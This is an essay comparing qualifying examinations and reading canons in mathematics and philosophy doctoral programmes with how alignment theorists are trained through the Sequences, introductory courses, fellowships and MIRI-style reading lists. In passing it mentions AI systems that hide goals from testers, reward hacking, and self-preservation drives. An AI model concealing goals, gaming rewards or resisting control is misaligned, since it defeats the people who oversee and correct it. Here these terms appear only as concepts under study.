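# Shared canon and qualifying examinations in the training of alignment theorists

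## What a canon and a qualifying examination do, and how alignment theorists train without them

Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue intended goals, as distinct from experiments on existing models. Alignment theorists ask, for instance, what it means for a system to have a goal, or when a person would be justified in trusting a machine. They come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economics, according to MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in Berkeley that matches newcomers with mentors and has a theory track.

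Older theoretical subjects train their entrants more uniformly. Many doctoral programmes require students to pass a qualifying examination, which some departments call a preliminary or comprehensive examination, before starting the dissertation. The examination is usually based on a canon, the works, techniques and problems that members of a field can assume one another to know. Alignment theory has no qualifying examination, and people disagree about whether it has a canon.

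By her second year, a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard has to show that she can solve problems in six subjects, including algebra and complex analysis. Her advisor and fellow students can then mention a contour integral without first asking whether she has seen one. In alignment theory, one newcomer may have read essays on decision theory for five years without ever writing a proof, while another may have a doctorate in geometry but have first heard of the alignment problem last month. Nobody has examined either of them on the subject, so a mentor learns what they know by reading their work and talking to them.

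### The Harvard examination, and philosophy for comparison

Harvard's *The Qualifying Exam* describes the mathematics department's format. Students sit a three-hour paper on each of three consecutive afternoons. Each paper has six 10-point questions, one each in algebra, algebraic geometry, algebraic topology, differential geometry, real analysis and complex analysis. To pass a subject, a student needs at least 20 of the 30 points available across its three questions. Two complete solutions are enough, as are three answers worth seven points each.

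To pass the whole examination, a student must pass all six subjects in one sitting, or pass at least four and earn an A or A- in the basic graduate course for each of the others. A high score in one subject cannot make up for a failing score in another. A student who scores 20 in every subject passes with 120 of 180 possible points, while a student who scores 30 in four subjects and 15 in the other two has 150 points but does not pass until she earns the two course grades.

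The department used to be less strict about this. Harvard's *The Qualifying Exam In Mathematics*, which accompanies past papers from 1990 to 2002, put the usual passing mark at about 100 of 180. A student with one weak area could get a conditional pass and then take an oral examination in that area. Then, much as now, the stated purpose was to measure the breadth of a student's knowledge.

Students first sit the examination at the start of their first term. They may take it several times without stigma, and the department expects them to pass by the second year, before they begin specialised study. The department says that passing early mainly shows that a student attended a university with a broad undergraduate programme in mathematics, and is "not a good predictor" of the quality of the eventual dissertation. It offers no figures for this. Early and late passers have also all covered the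 six subjects by the time they start research, so comparing them doesn't show how someone who never learned those subjects would fare.

Philosophy departments tend to teach the common material in courses and use the qualifying examination to test students on their own topics. UC Santa Cruz's *Program Requirements* is a fairly clear example. In the first year, doctoral students take at least one course in metaphysics and epistemology, one in the history of philosophy and one in moral philosophy, along with three electives. They must also get a B or better in an examination on introductory formal logic, although the programme director may let them take the undergraduate course instead. The qualifying examination, in the third year, covers an essay the student has written towards the thesis and the fields of scholarship it presupposes, so two students in the same year could be asked entirely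 different questions.

These students do share their first-year coursework, which the department intends as "a shared framework within which they can exchange ideas". According to the catalogue entry, UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy Ph.D*, the department picks three seminars each year that all first-year students must take, so each cohort takes the same seminars, though the next may read different books. Reading groups, independent studies and student seminars do not count towards this core, though reading groups are one of the main ways into alignment theory.

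Other philosophy departments divide their requirements similarly. Notre Dame's *Requirements* include a logic course, four distribution seminars and a history seminar on each of the ancient, medieval and modern periods, followed by an oral examination on an approved reading list. The University of Toronto sets a written and an oral examination on the student's own qualifying paper and reading list.

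### What an examination is for

Departments give several reasons for examining their students, and separating these reasons is useful because a field might want one of the effects and not the others.

An examination can show students the gaps in their knowledge. Harvard recommends using its own this way, and a student who fails differential geometry in September knows which course to take. An examination also makes people study, because it gives them a fixed date to prepare for. Past papers give them questions to practise on, and the University of Waterloo publishes its pure mathematics papers back to 1978.

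Qualifying examinations also exclude students. At Waterloo a doctoral student gets two attempts, and the university requires anyone who fails the second to withdraw. The rules in Indiana University's *Qualifying Exams* are gentler. A committee reviews written examination results together with coursework, teaching duties and a faculty endorsement, and encourages the students it does not recommend to finish with a master's degree. Physics departments examine for the same purpose. *Data-Driven by Design* (2026), an account of graduate programme design in physics, notes the concern that high-stakes examinations perpetuate barriers for students from minoritised groups. It also cites a study by Basir and Burkholder in which physics faculty thought it important to assess readiness but acknowledged that current examinations might need substantial revision to do so accurately.

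Finally, an examination lets other people rely on the result. UCLA (2022) requires its mathematics students to pass a four-hour Basic Exam in undergraduate analysis and linear algebra by the first quarter of their second year. The department calls this material a common core, and the instructors of many graduate courses and the people who set the seven later area examinations assume that students know it. A lecturer on functional analysis, for example, does not have to check whether the class can diagonalise a matrix. The rules in *Preliminary Examinations*, from a department with a core course sequence, explicitly define what a pass means. A first-level pass means that the student knows enough about a topic to do research in it with an advisor, while a second-level pass means a good grasp of the basic concepts but perhaps not enough for research. Harvard also relies on its own examination,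 and students who have passed no longer need letter grades in their mathematics courses.

Certification, which lets strangers rely on what someone knows, is the function of an examination that is hardest to replace. A learner can find her own gaps with an answer key, a study group with a timetable can make its members work, and any programme with more applicants than places excludes people. But a stranger can rely on a learner's knowledge only if someone else has checked it against a syllabus the stranger can look up, with a result the stranger can trust. Of these functions, certification matters most to the question of whether alignment theorists lose anything by having no examination.

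Actual examinations may not perform these functions well, and some departments do without one. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) describes qualifying examinations as widespread but little studied, with limited evidence for any standard practice. It recommends keeping AI tools out of timed exams that the department has not redesigned, because those exams may otherwise stop measuring independent command of the material. It also suggests giving perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the exam to tasks that call for judgement, such as finding the flaw in a proof, repairing a false theorem or comparing definitions, since questions on content alone may miss these abilities. An alignment theorist would probably care most about these tasks. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work.

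### Three senses of "canon"

A field's canon can mean works that everyone has read, techniques that everyone can use, or problems that everyone has worked. In mathematics, techniques and problems matter most. Harvard's rules name six subjects and no books, so it doesn't matter which author a student learned complex analysis from. Waterloo's old exam papers give everyone who prepares there a common set of problems. Shared reading matters more in philosophy, as Notre Dame's history requirements suggest.

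An example from alignment theory shows how much the three can differ. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds C. It will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so it ends up holding C again with three pence less. This is the simplest of the coherence arguments, which are supposed to show that an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function, a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes. Anyone who has read an essay on the subject can repeat this story. Stating the axioms under which a utility function can represent preferences, and proving that they suffice, takes more knowledge. Spending an afternoon dropping the axioms one at a time, to see which agents still avoid such losses, is different again.

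*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, released in May 2026 for a month-long course in alignment theory, include the claim that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies (those that leave it worse off for no gain) must behave as if it had preferences representable by a utility function. A commenter objected that his earlier post had made an important point against this claim, and that Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a mathematical research agenda in the field, had called this form of the argument a weak man. The coherence argument is familiar enough to appear in a course, but people who know it well disagree about what it proves, so a mentor learns rather little from hearing that a student "knows coherence arguments".

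Common ground consists of what the parties to a conversation know and know that the others know, so it isn't enough for each of them to have learned the canon. Two theorists may each have proved the representation theorem and still spend ten minutes explaining it to each other, because neither can tell that the other has proved it. A public examination removes that doubt. A book that everyone is confident everyone has read might also remove it, which is one reason to treat the canon and certification as separate questions.

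### How people enter alignment theory

Self-study is the oldest way into alignment theory, but it has an obvious difficulty, which is that learners can't easily tell whether they have understood the material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, published a research guide that listed subjects for would-be researchers to learn. In *Request for tests for the MIRI research guide*, a reader who wanted to work through it wrote that the biggest obstacle was the question "But how will I know if I actually learned the stuff?" The reader planned to use final examinations from course websites for topics that universities teach. The other topics had no such examinations, so the reader asked for tests to diagnose gaps in their own learning, not to exclude anyone.

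One attempt to fill the gap, *Alignment research exercises*, offers a few dozen problems to people who have done roughly the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. Some cover standard machine learning knowledge, and others are open research questions. Their compiler had not tried to solve them all and warned that the difficulty ratings might be far off. The exercises are useful for practice, but an examiner could not set a passing mark for them.

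Reading groups require less of participants. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from MIT's student alignment group MAIA, describes eight weekly summer meetings with experienced facilitators and no assigned work in between. The meetings introduce participants to the main ideas, but nobody tests whether they remember them.

More mathematical courses have appeared since 2025. *Announcement learning theory online course* offered six weeks of lectures, at four hours a week, to people with the proficiency of a mathematics major, with or without the degree. The more ambitious Iliad Intensive runs full-time and in person, for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 people contributed to the materials for its April 2026 cohort, including lecture notes and exercises with solutions. The topics range from reward learning and singular learning theory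 (a theory of learning that centres on the degenerate points of a model's parameter space) to decision theory and debate between AI systems. The organisers write that the day on the principles of learning is meant to establish "a shared conceptual vocabulary" for the days that follow, which is very close to the purpose of Santa Cruz's first-year seminars. But each module takes a day, and the organisers call some of them lightning tours, whereas Harvard gives its students until the second year to master six subjects.

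AFFINE, a month-long seminar held near Prague in the spring of 2026, worked quite differently. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes thirty participants who varied in their familiarity with the alignment problem and mostly had scientific or technical backgrounds. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on output. Participants could mark themselves in an app as able to explain a topic, and others could then book a session with them. Having to teach a topic is a strong reason to learn it properly, so this probably made people study, and it may also have exposed gaps in their knowledge. It was weak as certification because participants vouched for themselves.

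Universities have begun to teach the subject too. In the autumn of 2026 Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto is giving a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* describes it week by week. The course has room for 60 students and no formal prerequisites. The suggested reading includes the Iliad curriculum, and the page points to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. Somebody other than the learner gives a grade, but it depends on a final research project, so a student might do well with a project on neural network geometry and remember nothing from the week on agency and decision theory.

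From any of these starting points, people move on to short fellowships, which admit them largely on the work they have already produced. MATS accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and advises the rest to join other research programmes, do their own projects and publish blog posts on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A good post shows that its writer can do one piece of work, but it is much weaker evidence of their knowledge of topics the post doesn't cover, which a breadth examination would test.

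### What a mentor can assume

The mentors' requirements suggest that they rely on general ability and very little specific knowledge. MATS wants entrants to its theory track to have serious mathematical maturity and fluency in some kind of formal reasoning, such as proofs, probability, type theory or dynamical systems. It cares less about an applicant's background than about evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing. Requirements within the track vary considerably. One mentor wants statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics, while another requires no qualifications and looks for clear and curious thinking. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations (the branch of alignment theory that seeks mathematical accounts of agents and their goals), describes a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. In another MATS listing, a stream on singular learning theory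 requires only shallow familiarity with the theory itself.

Alignment theorists probably share some vocabulary. Sydney AI Safety expects applicants to its fellowship to know a handful of core concepts, whether or not they have completed a course. These include the orthogonality thesis (that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal), instrumental convergence (that agents with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources) and reward hacking (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted). People can learn these concepts from reading, and the organisers relax the requirement for candidates with deep knowledge of a particular threat.

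The mentor has to teach the rest. In one MATS stream, on how neural networks represent the world, the two mentors meet their fellows in person early on to bring them up to speed on the theory. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, by a mentor in agent foundations, describes a three-month fellowship in which the four fellows spent most of their time getting up to speed. The same had happened in an earlier project with mostly different people, and he concluded that it "still takes about three months to on-board people". A MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks, unless it is extended.

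Those three months can't simply be attributed to the lack of an examination. Mathematics students also need time to acquire their background, often more than a year, but they do so in courses where one lecturer teaches many people at once. Dovetail's fellows learned during the fellowship itself, under one mentor who was following four separate projects. Some of what they had to learn was specific to his research agenda, and no general examination would have covered it.

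Whether alignment theory should copy the older departments depends on two questions. The first is whether it already has a canon of shared works, techniques or problems. The second is whether the lack of certification does harm that a common examination would prevent, such as taking up mentors' time or leaving theorists unable to follow one another's work.

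## The view that the Sequences and introductory courses already form a canon

Between 2006 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote about 700 blog posts on how to reason well. His readers call them the Sequences, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong for people who wanted to discuss them. People who argue that alignment theory already has a canon usually start with these posts, because many alignment writers use ideas from them without explaining them. They also point out that, since 2021, thousands of newcomers have taken courses that grew out of a single syllabus.

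People who hold this view can point to how alignment researchers write. Yudkowsky, for instance, has written about the dangers of AI for readers he assumes already know about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and he sends everyone else to a different introduction. A writer can do that only if most of the audience has already met a shared body of ideas. If so, newcomers can learn what their colleagues expect them to know by reading the same material, and a formal syllabus would add little.

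### What the Sequences teach

In *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the site's lead moderator compares the Sequences to calculus at a mathematics conference and Shakespeare at a literature club. According to the guide, LessWrong users expect one another to know certain concepts, and enough of these come from the Sequences that the moderators strongly encourage newcomers to read them.

One of the moderator's examples is conservation of expected evidence, a rule of Bayesian reasoning, in which people hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the laws of probability. Under this rule, your present credence in a hypothesis must equal the average of the credences you would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely you think each result is: P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|¬E)P(¬E).

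Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. She plans a test that she thinks has a 25 per cent chance of coming out positive, and a positive result would raise her credence to 80 per cent. A negative result must then lower it to 40 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. She can't treat a negative result as further evidence of the hidden goal because a clever model would conceal it. It is easy to make this mistake when arguing about deceptive AI, so it helps if colleagues can point it out in three or four words.

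Yudkowsky also gave alignment writers a way to talk about optimisation, which he described as steering the world into a small set of outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He proposed measuring it in bits, by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the process has exerted ten bits of optimisation. The definition doesn't involve consciousness or understanding, so theorists can use it to discuss what a system would bring about while disagreeing over whether it thinks.

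Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value is about a powerful optimiser with almost the right goal. He imagined an agent with every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever, which most people would regard as a terrible future. Many alignment theorists, including those who think Yudkowsky's answer too pessimistic, start from this thought when they ask how accurately an AI system's goals must match ours.

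Inferential distance is the number of steps of explanation between a speaker's conclusion and what the listener already accepts. Yudkowsky argued that people habitually underestimate it because our ancestors lived in small groups whose members knew much the same things. He gave alignment theorists a name for the trouble they would have without a canon.

Much of this material is older than the Sequences. In a 2014 comment that the moderator quotes in the guide, Yudkowsky estimated that 60 per cent of the ideas were standard positions, 25 per cent were available elsewhere to anyone who looked hard, and 15 per cent were original. A probabilist knows conservation of expected evidence as the fact that a Bayesian's successive credences form a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. She may not recognise the LessWrong name, and a LessWrong reader may never have heard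 of a martingale, so each could wrongly conclude that the other lacked the idea.

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post and comment before it appears. They are more likely to approve one that shows an understanding of the basics the Sequences cover and an awareness of earlier discussion. They tell new users that they can start without having read everything, and offer a selection of 50 posts as an introduction. They hold newcomers who write about AI to particularly high standards, and they put rejected submissions on a public page.

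The moderators' review of submissions is the closest thing the Sequences have to an examination, but it only loosely resembles one. The moderators judge one piece of writing on a subject the writer chose, and a submission can pass just by not contradicting the basics.

### How many people have read them

LessWrong users run an unofficial survey of themselves in most years. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls the demographic data "our best view into who's using the site". In the 2024 survey, 270 people answered a question about how much of the Sequences they had read. Of these, 111 (41 per cent) had read all or nearly all, and 38 (14 per cent) about three quarters. Only 26 (just under 10 per cent) had never looked at them or never heard of them.

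These figures are high for a work of this length, and higher than in 2011, when 23 per cent of about 1,090 respondents had read almost all of the Sequences. But the 2024 survey had 279 respondents, about half of whom had taken an earlier survey, so the rise may only mean that committed readers kept answering. Fewer than a quarter of the 2024 respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community without qualification, so the survey describes LessWrong's users much better than it describes alignment theorists.

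Even on LessWrong, a writer can't safely assume that a reader knows the whole of the Sequences. The chance that two randomly chosen 2024 respondents had both read at least three quarters of them is about 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30). It is safer to assume that readers know the most quoted ideas, because people also pick these up in conversation. A commenter on the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* seems to have considered both reading and conversation when he doubted that a handbook from a rationality workshop belonged among the foundational texts. He said that most of the site's core users hadn't read it and that people didn't use it much in conversation. The Sequences would pass either test among LessWrong's regular users.

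The Sequences are less established as a canon in the neighboring effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Its university groups have introduced many students to AI safety. *Read the Sequences*, a post on the movement's forum, describes newer members who haven't read much of "the canonical LessWrong content" and dismiss it as weird or unimportant. The post tries to persuade them to read it, which would hardly have been necessary if the Sequences were already common ground between the two communities.

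### The course syllabus of 2021 and its successors

Many students from those groups learned about alignment from a course instead. Richard Ngo (2021), in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, outlined an online programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Effective Altruism Cambridge ran it, and the latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants read for about two hours a week and then met in groups of four to six to discuss the readings.

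After an optional week on machine learning, the course's first week covered AGI and when it might arrive. The second week was about misaligned goals. It distinguished outer alignment, the problem of specifying a training objective that captures what designers want, from inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt that objective. The third week covered how misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe. The fourth covered training methods that use human demonstrations and feedback, and the fifth covered those that break a task into parts that people can check. The sixth week combined interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, with MIRI's mathematical agenda, and the seventh was on governance.

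None of the core readings named in Ngo's outline is by Yudkowsky, though several are by people who worked at MIRI, and the chapter on instrumental convergence from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers ideas that LessWrong readers would recognise. A newcomer could finish the course without opening the Sequences, or read all 700 posts without learning how a reward model works. The people who say that alignment has a canon are therefore talking about two bodies of reading, and a newcomer may know only one.

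Popular introductions may also have passed on a mistaken assumption. A former participant wrote under Ngo's post that they had once thought any AGI must pursue large-scale goals, because AI systems are trained with an objective function. The commenter thought that popular introductions, including Yudkowsky's, rested on the same assumption, and had realised only during the course that it could be false. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and swapped in a reading that dealt with it better, so in 2021 even the required texts on a central question could be changed after one comment.

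Other groups took up the syllabus quickly. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) put it first on a list of curricula for local groups. Brown AI Safety Team's *Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) includes the same introductions to machine learning and reinforcement learning that Ngo assigned three years earlier. Effective Altruism Cambridge's programme became BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that now runs free courses for people around the world. It also lets local organisers run independent versions of its current courses (BlueDot Impact, 2026). As a result, students in different groups may well have read the same articles.

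### What the courses have kept and dropped

The contents have changed considerably, and the most important change for alignment theorists concerns agent foundations. In 2021 every participant was supposed to read two pieces on MIRI's approach, which Ngo estimated would take 55 minutes in total. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* reports that by early 2023 agent foundations had a full set of readings, about 100 minutes long, but only as an alternative to the default week on governance. Ngo also wrote a more advanced curriculum, Alignment 201, in which agent foundations was one of the optional tracks for the last two weeks.

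BlueDot Impact's present course, *Technical AI Safety*, is further from theory. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. The main topics are reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), interpretability, evaluations, AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to judge). Agent foundations is not a main topic, and neither is inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from their behaviour), which took up part of a week in 2021.

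Some subjects have remained in the introductory courses. Ngo's fourth week covered learning from human feedback, and his fifth covered methods for breaking up tasks, which now come under scalable oversight. Interpretability has grown from about an hour of reading in 2021 to a week in 2023 and a main topic today. MAIA's summer 2026 syllabus still has separate weeks for outer and inner alignment. It also includes specification gaming, the subject of the first reading in Ngo's second week. Sydney AI Safety expects its applicants to understand the same idea under the name reward hacking.

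Participants' accounts suggest that the newer material has come in quickly. One participant's notes on the 2025 course, also called *Technical AI Safety*, mention data poisoning, training data filtering and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly from written principles. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer says he came away with "at least a working map" of parts of the field that were new to him. That is a reasonable result for a six-week course, and it is probably what most people entering AI safety need. But because the material has changed, a 2021 graduate and a 2026 graduate would each know things that the other had never had to read.

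Two textbooks might settle the canon's contents more firmly than a syllabus that its organisers can edit at any time. The AI Safety Atlas, from the French Centre for AI Safety, stays fairly close to the courses, with chapters on specification, scalable oversight and interpretability. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, is broader and has whole chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems. Both books cover catastrophic risk and governance, but neither is designed to train people to prove theorems about agents, so alignment theory still lacks the equivalent of a graduate algebra text in either of them.

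### What the certificates attest

A course could change its contents and still certify what each cohort had learned. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for the introductory course that the organisation recommends taking first, says that participants who complete the course receive a digital certificate they can share with employers. Each session involves about three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion with around eight other people. BlueDot Impact also has an attendance policy for its courses. The course page doesn't mention an examination, and the outline of Ngo's original course didn't include one either, only weekly exercises and a final project.

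So the certificate shows that its holder took part in the course. A facilitator who has talked with someone for ten or twelve hours will probably have a good idea of what that person understands, but the certificate doesn't record this. BlueDot Impact gives priority for its follow-up course, the *Technical AI Safety Project*, to applicants who have finished the technical course, but that follow-up is also open to people who can show equivalent knowledge. A mentor elsewhere could likewise treat the certificate as a sign that the holder has probably come across the main terms.

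It is hard to establish how many people hold that much in common. BlueDot gives its total since 2022 as over 5,000 on one page, over 10,000 on another and 12,000 on a third. The 5,000 figure is probably the oldest, since it appears beside a fundraising total of $35 million, while the page with 10,000 has $71 million. All three totals seem to cover the whole organisation, which also teaches governance and biosecurity, and BlueDot doesn't give completion rates beside them. The totals therefore don't show how many people finished a technical alignment course or went on to do theory.

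### What machine learning researchers know

Alignment theorists also need to talk to people who came through neither LessWrong nor a course, and one survey gives some idea of what such people know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9 per cent, or ten people at most, were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

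| Concept | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80 | 77 |
| Instrumental convergence | 70 | 63 |
| Scalable oversight | 63 | 58 |
| AI alignment problem | 30 | 33 |
| Markov random fields | 44 | 41 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26 | 43 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 2 |

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect. Only 8 per cent of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence that well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his results imply that about 16 per cent more knew a little about it and that some of the remaining 63 per cent had at least heard the term.

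An idea that is basic on LessWrong was therefore unfamiliar to most of these experts. Alignment theorists could still have a canon, because a canon only has to be known within its field. But MATS recruits theorists from several established subjects, and if people trained in machine learning often don't know these terms, mentors should not expect newcomers from mathematics or physics to know them either.

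The machine learning rows make the comparison less one-sided. Empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, is one of the first ideas in learning theory. More than two fifths of respondents had at most heard of it, though the share among academics was much lower. So even a mature field with textbooks and university courses doesn't give all its members the same vocabulary. Respondents rated themselves, however, and some may use the method every day without knowing its name.

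Just over half of the respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them must have reached that opinion without knowing the term. The ten or so safety researchers were more familiar with the alignment concepts than the other respondents, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and they were far too few to show what alignment theorists in general know. Field also points out that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would mean that machine learning experts as a whole are even less familiar with the concepts than the survey suggests.

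### Vocabulary without technique

There is good evidence for a canon of works within each community. Most regular LessWrong users who answered the survey had read much of the Sequences, and people who took an introductory course in the same year had mostly read the same articles. The two lists differ, but people from either background are likely to recognise instrumental convergence. Ngo did not present his list as settled doctrine, and in Alignment 201 he tells readers not to assume that researchers agree on how useful any given direction is. Some people worry that shared reading makes people in a field think alike.

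Knowing the vocabulary does not guarantee technique, as the optimisation measure shows. Suppose a control system leaves an error of 1/1,024 on a scale from 0 to 1, where smaller errors are better. If every error on the scale counts equally, only 1/1,024 of the possible outcomes are at least as good, so the system has exerted ten bits of optimisation. If we instead measure outcomes by the square root of the error and count those values equally, the fraction becomes 1/32, and the system has exerted only five bits. The number depends on how one spreads probability over the outcomes, which the verbal definition leaves open. Someone trained in probability would ask about this almost at once, but someone who has only read the essay can talk fluently about "optimisation power" without noticing it.

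The course authors don't claim to teach this kind of skill. In the guide to a later version of his syllabus, Ngo describes the aim as "a high-level understanding" of the alignment problem and says the curriculum doesn't try to teach practical programming or machine learning. Participants choose one of two exercises each week, so two people could finish the course without having done any of the same exercises.

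There may be a few shared problems at the research level. One track of Alignment 201 spends two weeks on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Many alignment researchers could state that problem, but fewer have spent a week trying to solve it and learned from experience why the obvious solutions fail.

A mentor who hears that an applicant has read the Sequences and finished a BlueDot course can skip explaining instrumental convergence. She still can't tell whether the applicant could find the gap in a proof about it. To judge that, she would have to look at the applicant's mathematics, and the mathematics that theorists ask for varies by research agenda.

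## The view that each research agenda has its own canon: the mathematical reading lists compared

A theorist who models AI systems as programs that prove theorems about one another needs mathematical logic, while one who studies which solution a neural network reaches during training needs Bayesian statistics and some geometry. Each may have little use for the other's mathematics, so alignment theory might have a small canon for each research agenda (a line of work with its own questions, methods and assumptions) rather than one large canon.

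Specialisation is normal in mathematics too. A number theorist and a probabilist can't read each other's papers, but they took many of the same courses before they specialised. Alignment researchers have published prerequisite lists since 2013, and comparing these lists shows whether newcomers to different agendas are at least advised to start with the same material.

### What MIRI wanted people to study

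In January 2013 Louie Helm of MIRI published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a list of 22 university courses he had compiled with some of his interns. "Friendliness" was MIRI's word at the time for roughly what researchers now call alignment. Helm first thought it was a programming problem, but came to see it as mostly a mathematical one because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making.

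Five of the 22 courses were in set theory and logic, including one on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. One of these theorems states that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Helm saw this as an obstacle to AI systems that improve themselves. Before a system handed control to a rewritten version of itself, it would ideally prove that the new version reasons soundly, but Gödel's theorem would prevent this if both versions used the same axioms.

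The other courses ranged from linear algebra and probability theory to parallel computing and cognitive science. Helm mentioned game theory and decision theory only in a closing line of subjects to "also look into", and a commenter objected that an AI dealing with other agents would need game theory. Helm wrote that MIRI rarely heard from aspiring researchers who knew most of the material. His list therefore described the people MIRI hoped to find, and few newcomers in 2013 could have assumed that a colleague knew all of it.

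Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* narrowed the requirements considerably in late 2014. Soares said at the time that he had included only what people directly needed to understand MIRI's active technical research, whereas he thought Helm had included whatever seemed useful. He told readers to learn the basics, mainly set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then to study one topic in depth, such as decision theory or corrigibility (the problem of building a system that lets its programmers correct it). He listed seven more subjects, including linear algebra, topology and category theory, under "Other Tools" and described them as helpful but unnecessary.

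A paper in the guide's section on decision theory shows why logic was among the basics. In the paper, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Each therefore seems stuck waiting for the other to cooperate first.

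The two programs cooperate. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and C will be true. This reasoning can be carried out in the programs' formal system, so the system proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that proves this sentence must also prove C. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates. Someone who hasn't studied logic could remember the result, but probably couldn't work out what happens if one of the programs also requires a proof that the other would punish a defector.

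### A list built on breadth

John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, took nearly the opposite approach in his 2021 *Study Guide*. He reasoned that if the obviously relevant tools were enough to solve alignment, people would already understand the problem. He therefore advised students to learn a little about many subjects, keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind, and try each new tool on one of them.

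His list includes a good deal of physics, economics and biology. He recommends biology because evolution has produced many systems that behave like agents, and economics because he expects a successful theory of agency to involve structures like markets. In one of his practice problems, each of N economists has a utility function and a basket of goods, and the task is to find the distribution of goods after they finish trading. He says that not studying statistical mechanics was probably the biggest mistake in his undergraduate coursework.

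Wentworth thinks alignment theorists must be comfortable writing proofs, but he advises them to skip the core courses in analysis, where students often learn this skill. Analysis is the rigorous theory of limits, continuity and integration. He prefers to learn the useful parts in courses on theoretical mechanics, mathematical finance or differential equations. A commenter replied that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the fundamentals of modern mathematics, and that any higher mathematics requires analysis. Wentworth answered that he would skip all three prerequisites because later courses review whatever is useful in them.

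He also tells readers they don't need to study everything on the list, because each subject adds to the range of ideas they can draw on. Four years later, one reader reported that he had studied this material and found it very useful for modelling the world, though he didn't yet know whether it would help to improve the world. Two people who followed the guide could still have studied few of the same subjects, as one might choose control theory and economics while the other chose algorithms and biology.

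### The three lists compared

The table compares the three lists. "Core" means that the author recommends the subject to people preparing for his kind of alignment work, although nobody has to study all of Wentworth's core subjects. "By topic" means that only people who choose certain topics need it. The Soares column describes the latest version of the guide, and the Wentworth column includes his replies to commenters.

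| Subject | What theorists use it for | Helm | Soares | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and Bayesian inference | Reasoning from uncertain evidence | core | core | core |
| Machine learning | Understanding systems that learn from data | core | core | core |
| Artificial intelligence | Search and planning | core | core | core |
| Linear algebra | Calculating in many dimensions | core | optional | core |
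| Algorithms and complexity | Telling which problems take too long to solve | core | optional | core |
| Numerical analysis | Controlling errors in approximate calculation | core | absent | core |
| Logic | Analysing agents that reason by proof | core | core | concepts only |
| Set theory | Stating definitions and proofs precisely | core | core | absent |
| Computability | Finding what no program can do | core | core | absent |
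| Category theory | Carrying ideas between branches of mathematics | core | optional | absent |
| Program verification | Proving that code meets its specification | core | optional | absent |
| Game theory | Analysing several agents at once | optional | by topic | core |
| Decision theory | Defining what an agent should choose | optional | by topic | absent |
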